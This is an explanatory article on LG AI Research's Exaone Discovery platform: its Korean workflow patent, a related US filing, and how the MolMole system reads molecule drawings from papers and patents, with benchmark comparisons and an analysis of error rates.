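# Exaone Discovery: LG AI Research's patented platform for finding new materials and drugs

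## What is Exaone Discovery, and what did LG announce in February 2026?

Exaone Discovery is a software platform for finding new materials and drugs. It identifies molecules in scientific papers and patents, answers researchers' questions about them, and predicts which new substances are worth making in the laboratory. LG AI Research, the AI institute of the South Korean conglomerate LG Group, develops the platform. On 3 February 2026 the institute announced that it had registered a Korean patent on the technology. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, gave the patent number as 2869378. The full number is 10-2869378, where the prefix 10 marks a patent for an invention.

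LG described the patent as unusually broad. It said most AI patents protect a formula or an algorithm, whereas this one covers a whole chain of research work, from extracting molecular structures from a document to predicting new substances. Asia Business Daily's *Reviewing 40 Million Substances in a Single Day* (2026) reported that LG calls it a "blocking patent", meaning one that competitors cannot easily design around, and believes anyone offering a similar system would need a licence. This is LG's interpretation of its own patent. Financial News' *LG AI Research Registers AI Patent to Accelerate New Materials* (2026) and DigitalToday carried the same announcement in much the same words, so the three reports do not independently confirm LG's claims.

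The platform labels molecules found in a document with short tags such as "m3" or "m5". A researcher can select a structure on the page or mention its tag in an ordinary question, without typing a chemical formula. Asia Business Daily and DigitalToday both loosely call the platform's output "experimental results". The answers are predictions, and somebody still has to make the substance and test it.

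LG also says the platform identifies promising substances dozens of times faster than conventional methods. In its one worked example, a review of cosmetic ingredients went from 22 months to one day. That would be several hundred times faster, so the two figures are unlikely to measure the same thing.

The February announcement listed cosmetic ingredients, battery materials and drugs as the fields in which LG uses the platform. By July, LG AI Research's *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* (2026) had added hair-care ingredients, semiconductor materials and immersion cooling fluids, the liquids in which data-centre operators submerge servers to cool them. Work in a listed field may be anywhere from early research to a substance close to sale. LG says it aims to create a "chemical agentic AI", software that carries out a series of research steps with less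 human direction.

LG calls its research assistant the "AI Co-Scientist", and Google has a separate system of the same name. In February, LG described Exaone Discovery as the core technology behind the AI Co-Scientist, but on its July page it describes the AI Co-Scientist's core technologies as powering Exaone Discovery. For most purposes, LG's two names refer to the same body of work.

### LG AI Research and the Exaone models

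LG Group set up LG AI Research in December 2020 to do AI research for the whole group. IDTechEx's *LG AI Research* (2025), a profile by a market-research firm, lists it as a subsidiary of LG Corporation, the group's holding company. Much of its work is for sister companies such as LG Chem, which makes petrochemicals, and LG Household & Health Care, which makes cosmetics. By July 2026, the institute counted 363 papers at leading AI conferences and 838 patent applications, 371 of them in Korea.

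Exaone is the institute's family of AI models. LG announced the first in December 2021 and reached version 4.0 in July 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Chief* (2025). Daum's *LG shows off latest Exaone AI* reported that a companion to version 4.0 can interpret images and molecular formulas as well as text. The largest model so far is K-Exaone 2.0, which LG released in July 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. It has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, up from 236 billion in its predecessor, according to *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (권 and 서, 2026).

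LG presents Exaone Discovery as a platform, though news reports sometimes call it a model. It is not one of the numbered Exaone models, and the components LG has named are chemistry tools for reading documents, designing molecules and predicting syntheses. A higher score for K-Exaone on a general test is therefore little evidence of how well Exaone Discovery picks out a battery additive.

### The problem the platform addresses

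Chemists develop a substance in rounds. They design a structure, synthesise it (make it from other chemicals), test how it behaves, then change the design and start again. Each round takes laboratory time, and the number of structures they could try has no practical limit. LG (2022) said its search for light-emitting materials for OLED displays, the screens in many phones and televisions, involved trillions of possibilities. It called the number of cases "virtually infinite" for the electrolyte (the liquid through which charge moves) of a lithium-sulfur battery. Chemists can't make them all, so much of the laboratory time needed depends on which ones they choose to make.

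A candidate is a molecule that someone has proposed for a use but that nobody has yet shown to work in the laboratory. Suppose no one had ever tried ethanol, the alcohol in hand sanitiser, as a solvent for a skin toner. A chemist could put it on a list with a thousand other liquids and ask whether each one dissolves the other ingredients, how quickly it evaporates, whether it irritates the skin, and whether a factory can make it cheaply. Screening is sorting the list by the answers to choose the few liquids worth making or testing.

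Screening can use measured or predicted values. Prediction lets a computer get through an enormous list quickly, but a substance that passes on predicted values can still fail when tested in the lab. In its cosmetics example, LG screened for candidates that would have the properties a cosmetic needs, be easy to synthesise, and not generate harmful substances.

To make such predictions, a computer needs the molecule in a form it can process. One common form is SMILES, which writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is written as CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row. The notation leaves out the hydrogen atoms because the usual rules of bonding determine their number. The order of the letters matters. COC has the same atoms as ethanol but is dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature.

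However, chemists seldom publish their molecules as SMILES. They draw them as atoms joined by lines and put the measured properties in tables and charts. A trained reader recognizes the molecule at once, but a conventional search program has only an image. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *LG AI, 논문 그림 속 분자까지 읽는다…엘스비어 연구 플랫폼에 적용*, gives the example of a drug researcher with a new candidate. A ten-year-old paper may already describe a similar substance, but if the structure appears only as a drawing, a search can miss it and the team may repeat old work.

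Turning the drawings into data is hard because missing one atom can produce an entirely different molecule, as LG researchers Jo, Chun and Kim note in *Release of MolMole, an AI That Understands Chemical Molecular Structural Formula Information* (2025). For example, ethanol is written as CCO in SMILES, and dropping one carbon leaves CO, which is methanol, a poison.

Even a correct SMILES string does not by itself connect a molecule to what chemists have written about it. *MolE-RAG* (2026), a paper on supplying language models with relevant chemistry texts, notes that the strings share little vocabulary with scientific literature. Chemists write "ethanol" or "ethyl alcohol", and almost never "CCO". The paper's method therefore searches with a molecule's common names, where a database has them, along with words for the property in question. A useful research assistant has to link the drawing,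 the string and the surrounding text, and LG emphasises this link in its description of the patent.

### From reading papers to designing substances

LG first showed the reading technology on 8 December 2022, at an online event for the institute's second anniversary. LG said people had previously needed to prepare the jargon, formulas, tables and images in scientific papers before an AI model could learn from them, but Exaone could now take them in directly and turn them into a database. LG's English release already calls the platform Exaone Discovery, while the Korean release of the same date, *초거대 AI ‘엑사원’, 산업 현장 난제 해결사로 나섰다* (2022), describes the technology without that name.

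LG's most specific claim in 2022 was about optical chemical structure recognition (OCSR), which converts a picture of a molecule into a form a computer can use. Earlier systems described the whole molecule as a single string, much like writing a caption for the picture. LG's method recognised each atom and each type of bond, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted a paper on it by LG's researchers. In its English release, LG claims a more than hundredfold advantage over existing models in "recognition rate and efficiency". In the Korean release, it claims this for efficiency alone, which is more believable because a recognition rate cannot rise a hundredfold unless the older systems were failing on nearly every molecule.

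At that stage, LG described the platform as reading documents and storing what it found. LG also presented AI models for battery electrolytes, OLED materials and personalised cancer vaccines at the same event, but as separate projects with their own prediction models.

The formal launch came on 19 July 2023, when LG introduced Exaone Discovery as one of three platforms alongside version 2.0 of the Exaone model. The other two were Exaone Universe, for answering experts' questions, and Exaone Atelier, for design work with images. LG's *초거대 멀티모달 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 2.0’ 공개* (2023) assigns Exaone Discovery a much larger job than the one described seven months before. In a demonstration, LG staff looked for an additive for environmentally friendlier batteries by putting questions to Universe and Discovery together. The work went through four stages:

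- a review of the specialist literature
- the extraction of molecular information from it
- the design of a new material's structure, with a tool LG called Universal Molecular Design
- a prediction of how the synthesis would turn out, with a tool LG called Neural Chemical Synthesis

LG expected the platform to cut the number of trial syntheses from more than 10,000 to a few dozen, and development time from 40 months to five. It made these forecasts before the platform was available to its users. LG planned to open it to the group's own chemistry and biology researchers in the last quarter of 2023.

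LG's 2023 demonstration had already shown, or come close to showing, software that could read documents, extract molecules, answer questions and predict new substances. In the February 2026 announcement, LG put new emphasis on how these functions connect. The software assigns each extracted molecule an identifier, which the researcher can refer to in a question, and the prediction follows from that question. The 2023 release mentions no such identifiers. LG's argument for the patent's strength rests largely on this connection. LG says users of a rival system with equally good models would still have to enter or link the structures by hand.

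In September 2026, LG announced plans to extend the platform with an autonomous laboratory, in which a model predicts the outcome of a synthesis, robots carry out the experiment, and the AI system learns from the result and designs the next one (Nam, 2026, *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*). 김 (2026), in *LG, 제조·금융·과학에 '엑사원' 투입…전문가 AI 사업화 속도*, reported that the laboratory would start operating at the end of the year.

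On 11 November the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology signed a memorandum of understanding with LG AI Research. The institute plans to use Exaone Discovery in its own research, test the candidates the platform proposes, and explore ways to use the results to improve the model. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said at the signing that an AI-proposed candidate becomes valuable to researchers only once experiments have verified it, according to 구 (2026), in *AI가 신물질 찾고 과학자가 검증”…화학硏·LG, 연구개발 혁신 맞손*. The agreement matters because it could produce test results from a laboratory outside LG Group, though there are none yet.

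### What a patent is

A patent is a set of exclusive rights that a state grants to an inventor for a limited time in exchange for a public description of the invention. *Patents*, a guide from Jamaica's intellectual property office (JIPO), explains that an application typically needs one or more claims, which define the invention, and that the invention must be new, inventive and useful. Others need the owner's permission only for what the claims cover. Protection generally lasts 20 years from the filing date and applies only in the country or region that granted the patent, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

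Patent No. 10-2869378 therefore gives LG rights in South Korea, but LG would need a patent in the United States or Japan to stop a company from running a similar system there. The institute's 838 applications include 243 abroad and 224 under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant start seeking protection in many countries with a single filing. Those totals cover all the institute's inventions, from finance software to factory inspection. An application gives no right to stop anyone until a patent office grants it.

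## What does the patent cover, step by step?

News reports of LG's announcement paraphrase the claims of patent 10-2869378 but don't quote them, and they omit the patent's title, inventors, filing date and grant date. The description of the claimed steps below is therefore based on LG's summary, which Financial News and Asia Business Daily give in slightly different English. The Korean patent office publishes the full text of granted patents, so anyone can look up the claims by registration number and compare them with the summary.

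### When LG obtained the patent

LG announced the patent on 3 February 2026, but had probably held it for some months by then. Financial News reported only that LG had "recently completed" the registration. Korea numbers patents in the order it registers them, so the patent's number gives a rough date. Patent 10-2962304, about 93,000 numbers later, came out on 4 May 2026. Korea grants around 130,000 patents a year, so a gap of that size usually represents eight or nine months, which suggests that LG's patent was registered in late summer or autumn 2025.

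The priority date matters more than the grant date because it determines what counts as prior art (earlier public material that a challenger can use against the patent). It is usually the date of the first application for the invention. LG showed its document-reading technology in December 2022 and a fuller workflow in July 2023. Without the priority date, it is unclear whether those demonstrations came before or after the first application.

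### The claimed sequence

In LG's summary, the software extracts molecular structures from an unstructured document, assigns identifiers to them, predicts "specific labels" in response to a researcher's question, designs experiments and predicts new substances. LG names these steps but not the data that pass between them. For the steps to connect, the inputs and outputs would have to be roughly these:

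| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extract structures | A paper or patent, including its drawings | Each molecule in a form a computer can use, such as SMILES |
| Assign identifiers | The extracted molecules | The same molecules, each with a tag such as "m3" |
| Take a question | A researcher's sentence, or a structure selected on the page | A request about particular molecules |
| Predict the label | The request and the structures it concerns | A predicted property, reaction product or other answer |
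| Design experiments | The predictions and the researcher's aim | A proposed experiment |
| Predict new substances | Known structures and what the researcher wants from a new one | Structures of candidates |

Unlike a spreadsheet with a column of SMILES strings, an unstructured document doesn't store its contents in labelled fields. An example is a scanned patent with molecules drawn in the margins. LG's published recognition software turns such drawings into SMILES and two other standard chemical formats, according to Jo (2025).

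The identifiers work like cell references in a spreadsheet, where a user can type "A3" in a formula instead of copying the value in that cell. Chemists number the compounds in their papers, but the numbering restarts with each paper and some drawings have no number. The software's tags can point to any molecule it has extracted. The software has to keep each tag linked to the stored structure, or a question that uses the tag will refer to the wrong molecule.

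The phrase "predict specific labels" has two possible meanings. In machine learning, a label is the value a model learns to predict, such as "toxic" or a boiling point, so the step could be an ordinary chemical prediction. But Asia Business Daily also uses "labels" for tags such as "m3" and "m5", so the step could instead mean identifying which molecule the researcher is asking about. For example, if someone asks about "the chlorine compound in the second drawing", the software would have to work out that this is m5. A working system needs to do both, but which one the claim requires depends on its actual wording.

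The last two steps are the vaguest. "Designing experiments" could mean writing a full laboratory procedure, with quantities and temperatures, or just suggesting which two substances to combine. "Predicting new substances" could mean predicting the product of a reaction or inventing a structure with the properties a researcher wants. Inventing a structure is much more open-ended because a designer can start from almost anything, while a reaction's ingredients limit its products.

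The patent summary puts experiment design before the new substance, which makes more sense if the substance is the predicted outcome of an experiment. In its 2023 demonstration, by contrast, LG designed a new material's structure first and then predicted how its synthesis would turn out. The order is only weak evidence, because a press summary may not preserve the order of the claims.

Financial News also reported that the claims cover "methods and systems". A method claim covers carrying out a series of steps, and a system claim covers a computer set up to carry them out. Applicants often write both for the same invention because one company may sell the software and another may run it.

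### An illustration with aspirin

In a hypothetical example that doesn't come from LG, a chemist opens a paper with drawings of salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, the two ingredients of aspirin.

The software finds the drawings and converts them into SMILES. Salicylic acid becomes O=C(O)c1ccccc1O, where the lower-case letters stand for carbon atoms in a ring, and acetic anhydride becomes CC(=O)OC(C)=O. The software tags salicylic acid as m3 and acetic anhydride as m5, and stores each tag with its string.

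The chemist then asks what m3 and m5 form. The software looks up the tags, retrieves the two strings and passes them to a reaction prediction model, which estimates what substances will form when given molecules react. The model returns two more strings:

- CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, which is aspirin
- CC(=O)O, which is acetic acid, the acid in vinegar

The software turns this into a written answer that m3 and m5 form aspirin and acetic acid. A small group of atoms called an acetyl group moves from the anhydride to the salicylic acid, and the rest of the anhydride becomes acetic acid. The atoms balance, with 11 carbons, 12 hydrogens and six oxygens on each side.

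That answer covers what should form, but not how to make it or how much to expect. An experiment-design step might add that chemists usually warm the mixture with a little strong acid to speed up the reaction. A further step might propose new candidates, such as relatives of aspirin that a model predicts will irritate the stomach less.

A general chatbot could answer the aspirin question without this system, because the reaction appears in many textbooks. The tags are more useful for a molecule that has no common name and appears only as a drawing in one patent. Without them, the chemist would have to redraw the molecule or type out its string. The prediction would have to come from the molecule's structure, because no textbook describes it.

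Using a label in place of a structure can hide a reading error. If the software missed the oxygen attached directly to the ring when reading salicylic acid, it would store benzoic acid, a food preservative, as m3. The reaction model would still return an answer, and a chemist who typed only "m3" might not notice that it concerned the wrong molecule. Showing the stored structure beside the answer could help the chemist catch the mistake.

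### A similar application in the United States

LG has a pending US application, number 19/452,744, "Answer generation method and system", that closely resembles the first part of this sequence. LG filed it on 19 January 2026, two weeks before announcing the Korean patent, and the US patent office published it on 21 May. The application appears in IPQwery's *LG Management Development Institute Co., Ltd*, a list of patent filings by the LG company that files for LG AI Research.

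The listing names Rodrigo Hormazabal, Paul Bertens and Se Hui Han as the inventors. *Biography SMC Korea 2026* (2026), a speaker profile from the semiconductor industry association SEMI, describes Sehui Han, apparently the same person, as a lab leader in LG AI Research's Materials Intelligence Lab. Han trained as a chemical engineer and previously worked at LG Chem.

The abstract describes a system that takes a document, extracts its contents and stores them. When a user asks a question, the system selects the stored content relevant to the question, feeds it into a pre-trained chemical reaction prediction model, and uses the model's output to write an answer. The aspirin example follows the same steps, apart from the tags.

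| LG's summary of the Korean claims | Abstract of the US application |
|---|---|
| Extract molecular structures | Extract and store "content", without saying that it is molecular |
| Assign identifiers | Not mentioned |
| Take a researcher's question | Receive a question and find the stored content it concerns |
| Predict the label | Run a reaction prediction model and write an answer from its output |
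| Design experiments | Not mentioned |
| Predict new substances | Not mentioned, unless a reaction product counts |

The missing steps are weak evidence that the two inventions differ. *Search for structure in document section(s)*, a help page for the SureChEMBL database of chemical structures in patents, describes an abstract as only a very short summary of the invention. The US claims could include identifiers even though the abstract doesn't. They could also change before the US office decides whether to grant a patent.

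The two filings belong together if they are in the same patent family, which is a group of filings, often in different countries, that go back to the same first application. IPQwery lists no earlier application for the US filing, 19/452,744, so it is only a probable counterpart of the Korean patent. The files at the two patent offices should settle this, because an applicant who relies on an earlier filing has to identify it.

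The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date it relies on, but it published this one four months after filing. Unless LG asked for early publication, the application probably relies on an earlier one filed by about November 2024.

It may go back further. Applicants who begin with an international application generally have 30 months from their first filing to pursue it in the United States. Thirty months before 19 January 2026 was 19 July 2023, the day LG launched Exaone Discovery. This could be a coincidence, as applicants don't have to use the full period. But companies often file just before they make an invention public, and a filing in mid-2023 would also fit a Korean grant in autumn 2025.

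Two international applications that LG filed on 21 November 2025 may also be related. Both are on "document understanding", and IPQwery lists them under classification codes for searching chemical structures and predicting chemical properties. Their abstracts contain almost no detail about how the inventions work. Ah Ra Jo is listed as an inventor on both, and Se Hyun Chun on one. Their names match those of two LG researchers who have written about its molecule-reading software, so the applications may cover only the reading stage.

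The listing also covers only some of LG's filings abroad. It contains 231 applications, 147 international and 84 US. By November 2026 LG AI Research had filed 594 applications outside Korea, according to 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, AI 학습 데이터 저작권 분석 기술로 국가지식재산위원장상*. Some of the missing applications will be in other countries, and some will be too recent to have been published. A closer match to the Korean patent could be among them.

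Each national or regional patent office decides for itself whether to grant a patent, so there are no granted international patents. IPQwery's "In Force" label on all 147 international applications therefore does not mean that LG holds 147 granted patents. IPQwery lists all 84 US applications as "Pending".

### Workflow claims and algorithm claims

LG distinguishes its patent from most AI patents by the type of claim. An algorithm claim protects a particular way of calculating something or training a model. A workflow claim protects a sequence of operations, without necessarily specifying which model performs each one.

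LG's US application 19/407,850 shows what an algorithm claim might look like. It concerns a method for predicting a molecule's properties, and its abstract describes three stages of training:

1. A model learns about the three-dimensional shapes of molecules by removing random noise that the researchers have added to the data.
2. The knowledge in that model is transferred to a second model, which receives only flat, two-dimensional structures.
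3. The second model receives further training for the property that the researchers want to predict.

If LG obtained a patent with claims like that abstract, the claims would cover the training method, so a competitor could still predict the same property with a model trained another way.

A workflow claim can be harder to avoid by improving an algorithm. Suppose a claim covers extracting molecules, tagging them, taking a question about the tags and answering it with a reaction model. A competitor that invented a much better reaction model would still carry out all four steps. This seems to be what LG means when it says that a better algorithm won't get a rival around the patent.

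A product generally infringes a patent claim only if it includes every element of that claim, or something the law treats as equivalent, so each additional step in a claim gives competitors another possible way to avoid infringement. A rival system that answers questions about tagged molecules but never designs an experiment might not infringe if LG's claim requires all six steps, but it might if the claim ends with the answer.

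LG's description of the patent as covering the "entire" research process therefore leaves its scope unclear. A single claim that required the entire process would be narrower than one that required only the first four steps. However, the summary may combine steps from several claims. Patents usually have one or more independent claims, which stand alone, and dependent claims, which add conditions to them. LG could have a short independent claim on extraction, tagging and prediction, and a dependent claim that adds experiment design. That would give it much wider protection than one long claim.

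The contrast LG draws with other AI patents is also weaker than it sounds, because several of its own applications cover workflows rather than a single formula. One international application describes software that takes a dataset and a question in ordinary language, plans an analysis, writes the code and runs it. Another covers a system that extracts the components of a patent application, searches for earlier documents and reports on whether the invention is patentable. An examiner has approved the Korean patent's claims, which puts it further along than these applications, but claiming a chain of AI operations is not unusual in itself.

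The two types of claim can also work together. In December 2025 LG filed an international application for a single model that predicts reactions and molecular properties and writes descriptions of molecules. The inventors include Hormazabal and Han, who are also inventors on the US answer-generation application. Such a model could supply the predictions in the Exaone Discovery workflow. If patent offices granted both types of claim, a competitor might have to avoid both LG's sequence of steps and its way of carrying out one of them.

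## How does the software read molecules from papers and patents?

In May 2025, LG published *MolMole* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that takes whole document pages and returns the molecules and reactions drawn on them. The paper is the best public guide to how Exaone Discovery reads documents, though the platform's version of the system may have changed since.

### Why drawings of molecules are hard to read

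Chemists leave most carbon atoms out of their drawings. Ethanol, for example, is usually drawn as a short zigzag with "OH" at one end, and its two carbon atoms are the zigzag's corner and free end. A scanner that misses one of the zigzag's lines therefore also misses an atom.

A reader can tell that "benzcne" should be "benzene", but a misread molecule often looks like another valid one. *MolParser-Mobile* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single wrong symbol can also make the whole string invalid. This error is less serious because software can detect it automatically.

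Patents and papers pose different problems, according to Jo and colleagues. Patents are often low-resolution scans, with molecules packed closely together or placed inside tables. Papers are usually sharper, but their authors often colour parts of a molecule or its background.

In *MolRecBench-Wild*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) catalogued these difficulties in 5,029 drawings from 820 recent chemistry papers. They defined 18 visual problems, such as blur, stray arrows and overlapping text, and 19 chemical ones, such as metal atoms with unusual bonds or a coloured circle that stands for a group of atoms. About 93% of the drawings had at least one of these, and 42% had both a visual and a chemical problem. They chose the sample to include plenty of hard cases, so these are not the rates in an average paper. In one example, a program called DECIMER read "Ph", the abbreviation for a ring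 of six carbon atoms, as "Pb", the symbol for lead.

Some drawings also show a molecule's three-dimensional shape. A solid wedge means a bond points towards the reader, and a dashed wedge means it points away. Two molecules can have the same atoms and connections but differ in the directions of their bonds, and they may behave differently as drugs. A program has to tell a wedge from a thick line, sometimes in a scan where the two differ by a few pixels.

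Patents pose a further problem because they use Markush structures, drawings that each represent a family of molecules. The drawing has a fixed core with labels such as "R1" attached, and the text lists what R1 may be. If R1 has five options and R2 has ten, one drawing covers 50 molecules. The program has to read the text along with the drawing, and ordinary SMILES can't represent the list of options.

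### MolMole's three modules

Many earlier tools need a picture of a single molecule, so someone has to cut each drawing out of the document first. MolMole accepts the PDF itself and divides the work among three modules.

**ViDetect** finds the molecules and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one on the page. The box has to contain the entire molecule, because the later steps will miss any atom left outside it.

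Detecting molecules on a page is probably the easiest of the three jobs. A rival detector from Fang and colleagues scored 99.4% across 447 document pages on a measure that combines how many molecules a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises. A box drawn around a molecule counts as correct if it roughly matches the true one.

**ViReact** locates the reactants (the starting substances), conditions and products in a reaction diagram and labels each region by its role. In a diagram of the aspirin reaction, salicylic acid and acetic anhydride would be reactants, the "H₂SO₄" written over the arrow would be a condition, and aspirin would be a product. Simple diagrams run along one line, but others branch or loop back, so the module can't identify reactants simply by their position to the left of an arrow.

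In LG's published test data, every box on a page has a number, and the result of reading a reaction is three lists of those numbers. For example, boxes 0 and 1 might be the reactants, box 3 the conditions and box 2 the product.

**ViMore** recognises the atoms and bonds in each picture and writes the molecule as SMILES or in one of two other standard formats, InChI and Mol. A Mol file for ethanol lists three atoms with their positions and the two bonds connecting them, so it can preserve the layout of the drawing as well as the chemistry.

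ViMore first assembles the atoms and bonds into a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and then derives the string from it. This makes errors easier to trace than in caption-style OCSR programs, which write the string straight from the picture, because each atom in ViMore's answer corresponds to a place in the picture.

LG had been working on the graph approach since at least 2022. *CEDe* (Hormazabal, Park and colleagues, 2022), a paper from LG AI Research and the South Korean university KAIST, released a collection of drawings in which experts had marked individual atoms and bonds. The collection contains more than 700,000 of these marks and a million computer-generated pictures of molecules. Rodrigo Hormazabal and Sehui Han, who both worked on the paper, are also named as inventors on LG's US application for answering questions about documents.

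In *MolMole's Dual Contribution*, his notes on the MolMole paper, Heidenreich points out that LG trained MolMole's ViDetect and ViMore on private data and has not released the source code. Other researchers therefore can't retrain the system or check whether its training images resemble LG's test images.

### How LG tested it

LG first tested ViMore alone, on four commonly used public sets of molecule pictures. The program gets an already cropped picture, and its answer counts only if it matches the correct molecule exactly.

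| Test set | Pictures | Character |
|---|---|---|
| CLEF | 977 | Patent drawings, relatively clear |
| JPO | 449 | Japanese patents, mostly low resolution and irregular |
| UOB | 5,740 | Patent drawings, relatively clear |
| USPTO | 5,719 | US patents, often with complex structures |

Jo and colleagues compared ViMore with three established programs, DECIMER, MolScribe and MolGrapher, and reported that ViMore had the best results on three of the four sets. They emphasized the result on JPO, the set with the poorest pictures, and described the other results as better than or similar to those of the best rivals. JPO is also the smallest set, so each percentage point there represents only four or five pictures.

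These sets already left little room for a new system to stand out. According to Yang and colleagues, MolGrapher and another program, MolParser, both score above 90% on sets such as USPTO and UOB. The sets also don't test whether a program can find molecules on a page.

LG therefore built a second test from 300 patent pages and 250 pages of journal articles. Its staff marked the molecules and reactions and recorded the correct structures. To score a hit, a system has to pass two checks:

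- Its box must overlap the true box well enough. The measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and it must be at least 0.5.
- The SMILES string it produces must match the correct one.

The second check makes the test much stricter. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the software's box misses the rightmost 20 pixels, the overlap is 4,800 pixels out of 6,000, or 0.8, which passes easily. But if the missed strip contained an oxygen atom, the string would be wrong and the molecule would count as a miss.

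LG reported the results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported molecules that are correct, and recall is the share of molecules on the page that the system reports correctly. If a page has ten molecules and a system reports nine, eight of them correctly, its precision is 89% and its recall is 80%.

MolMole beat two combinations of existing tools on these measures, on both the patents and the articles. One was DECIMER's own detector and reader, and the other paired a detector called MolDetect with MolScribe. ViReact also did better than two programs for reading reaction diagrams, RxnScribe and ReactionDataExtractor 2.0.

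This is useful evidence that MolMole was competitive in 2025, but LG chose the test pages, wrote the answer key and trained its system on data that nobody else has seen. If LG's training pages resembled the test pages more than its rivals' training pages did, MolMole would have had an advantage that might not carry over to other documents.

LG published only part of the test set it had promised. In May 2025 Chun and colleagues expected the set to be available "around June", while Jo and colleagues said it would be available later that year. The download page for *MolMole_Patent300* contains only the 300 patent pages. LG withheld the 250 article pages because of copyright. The licence forbids commercial use and sharing modified versions.

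Anyone can now run another system on the patent pages, but without MolMole's code they can't easily run MolMole on other people's tests. MolMole is missing from the 2026 comparisons by Yang and colleagues, by Fang and colleagues and by the developers of OCSRGlyph, a newer reader, so those comparisons can't show whether it still beats the best alternatives.

### How errors add up over a document

A chemist usually wants all the molecules in a document, so small error rates add up quickly. If a program reads each molecule correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of reading ten molecules without a mistake is *p*¹⁰. The table applies this formula to the published accuracies of three other programs on three different tests.

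| Reader and test | Accuracy per molecule | Chance that all ten are right | Expected errors in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSRGlyph on US patent drawings | 93.8% | 53% | 0.6 |
| MolParser-Mobile on Uni-Parser Bench | 82.3% | 14% | 1.8 |
| MolScribe on difficult drawings from recent papers | 41.1% | About 1 in 7,400 | 5.9 |

Yang and colleagues count 2,469 molecule pictures in LG's 300 patent pages, or about eight per page, so ten molecules is not many. To have a 90% chance of reading all ten correctly, a program would need to get about 99% of individual molecules right. The table's figures also leave out molecules that a detector misses.

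Errors are unlikely to be independent. A bad scan affects every drawing on the page, and a patent may repeat the same hard-to-read core structure in 50 molecules. Errors then cluster, so more documents have no errors than the table suggests, while others have many more errors.

A user who asks about only two molecules needs only those two to be right. For the aspirin question about m3 and m5, the same calculation gives 88% at OCSRGlyph's accuracy and 68% at MolParser-Mobile's. (Real readers would do better on such simple molecules.)

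### Estimating confidence by marking the original picture

Nobody wants to check thousands of structures by hand, so a reader is much more useful if it can flag the ones it has probably misread. LG has a European patent application on a way to do this, with a filing date of 24 January 2025. In the application, Kim, Jo and Lee (2026), in *Device and method for measuring reliability of molecular structure prediction model*, set out a check that works in four steps:

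1. A first model reads the picture and predicts a graph of atoms and bonds.
2. The software goes back to the original picture and marks the places where those atoms and bonds should be, with different markings for different components.
3. A second model examines the marked picture and the predicted graph together, and gives a confidence score.
4. The software stores the structure in a database if the score reaches a set level.

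LG trains the second model to give one value when the marked picture and the graph match, and another when they don't. Chemists can draw the same molecule at many angles and in many styles, so a new drawing of a molecule may look quite different from the original. Marking the original picture avoids this problem.

In the earlier example of salicylic acid, the software missed the oxygen attached directly to the ring and stored benzoic acid instead. With this check, the "OH" beside the ring would be unmarked, and the second model could learn to treat unmarked ink as a sign of a possible error. Catching "Ph" misread as "Pb" would be harder, because the marking would be in the right place and the second model would have to read the letters more accurately than the first did.

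The benefit depends on how strict LG makes the check. In a hypothetical example, a program reads 1,000 molecules and gets 900 right. A check that rejects 80 of the 100 errors, along with 45 of the correct structures, would leave 875 molecules, about 98% of them right. Someone would need to review the 125 rejected molecules or do without them.

Another way to filter out mistakes is to compare the answers of several programs. To build a training set of about ten million pictures, Fang and colleagues ran three programs on each drawing and kept it only if all three gave the same answer. This fails when the programs share a weakness, which is quite possible here because two of them were versions of the same program. LG's check has the advantage of returning to the picture, but its second model could also have the same weaknesses as the first, especially if LG trained both on similar drawings.

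### Where the "over 100×" claim comes from

In February 2026, Asia Business Outlook's *LG AI Research Patents EXAONE Discovery AI for Science* reported LG's claim that the platform reads chemical structures "over 100× better than current models". The magazine did not say what LG measured.

The number dates from December 2022, when LG's English and Korean releases described it differently. The magazine seems to have taken it from that older material. Its other examples, including battery solvents, cancer vaccines and a process for centring camera lenses at LG Innotek, all appear in the 2022 English release. That release presented the lens project as separate work, but the magazine attributes it to Exaone Discovery.

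Both 2022 releases connect the figure to CEDe, LG's NeurIPS conference paper. The figure likely comes from the abstract, where Hormazabal and colleagues report that models which detect atoms and bonds could match or beat caption-style models "even with 100x fewer training examples".

If that is the source, LG measured how much training data the models needed. A detection model might learn as much from 10,000 pictures as a caption-style model learned from a million. This helps when experts have to label every picture, but it doesn't mean the trained model makes a hundredth of the errors or works a hundred times faster. The comparison is also with models from 2022 or earlier, so it is wrong to call them "current models" in a 2026 article.

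The saving matters less now that training pictures are easier to produce. Software can draw them from known molecules, so the correct label for each picture is already known. Fang and colleagues trained their caption-style reader on more than 18 million pictures, including several million synthetic ones, but used only about 91,000 that people had labelled.

### How newer readers and general models compare

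Specialised readers have continued to improve since LG published MolMole. Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026) reported in *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* that OCSRGlyph got 93.8% of the USPTO pictures exactly right, 1.8 percentage points more than the previous best system. OCSRGlyph writes SMILES directly from the picture, so the graph approach no longer leads on this test.

Small differences between published scores mean little unless the researchers used the same scoring rules. If the three-dimensional details don't count, OCSRGlyph's score rises to 96.2% and one older system's rises from 88.4% to 94.6%. Andonian and colleagues analysed 344 wrong answers, of which 196 had atoms connected wrongly and 136 had only the three-dimensional details wrong. The other 12 were not valid molecules, so a simple validity check would have missed 332 of the errors.

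Scores fall sharply on drawings from recent papers. MolGrapher, one of the programs that score above 90% on older patent sets, scored 20% on the drawings Yang and colleagues collected. The table compares several programs on that set and on two others that Fang and colleagues used, BioVista and Uni-Parser Bench.

| System | Type | Yang and colleagues' set | BioVista | Uni-Parser Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
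| MolParser-Mobile | Specialised | – | 80.1% | 82.3% |
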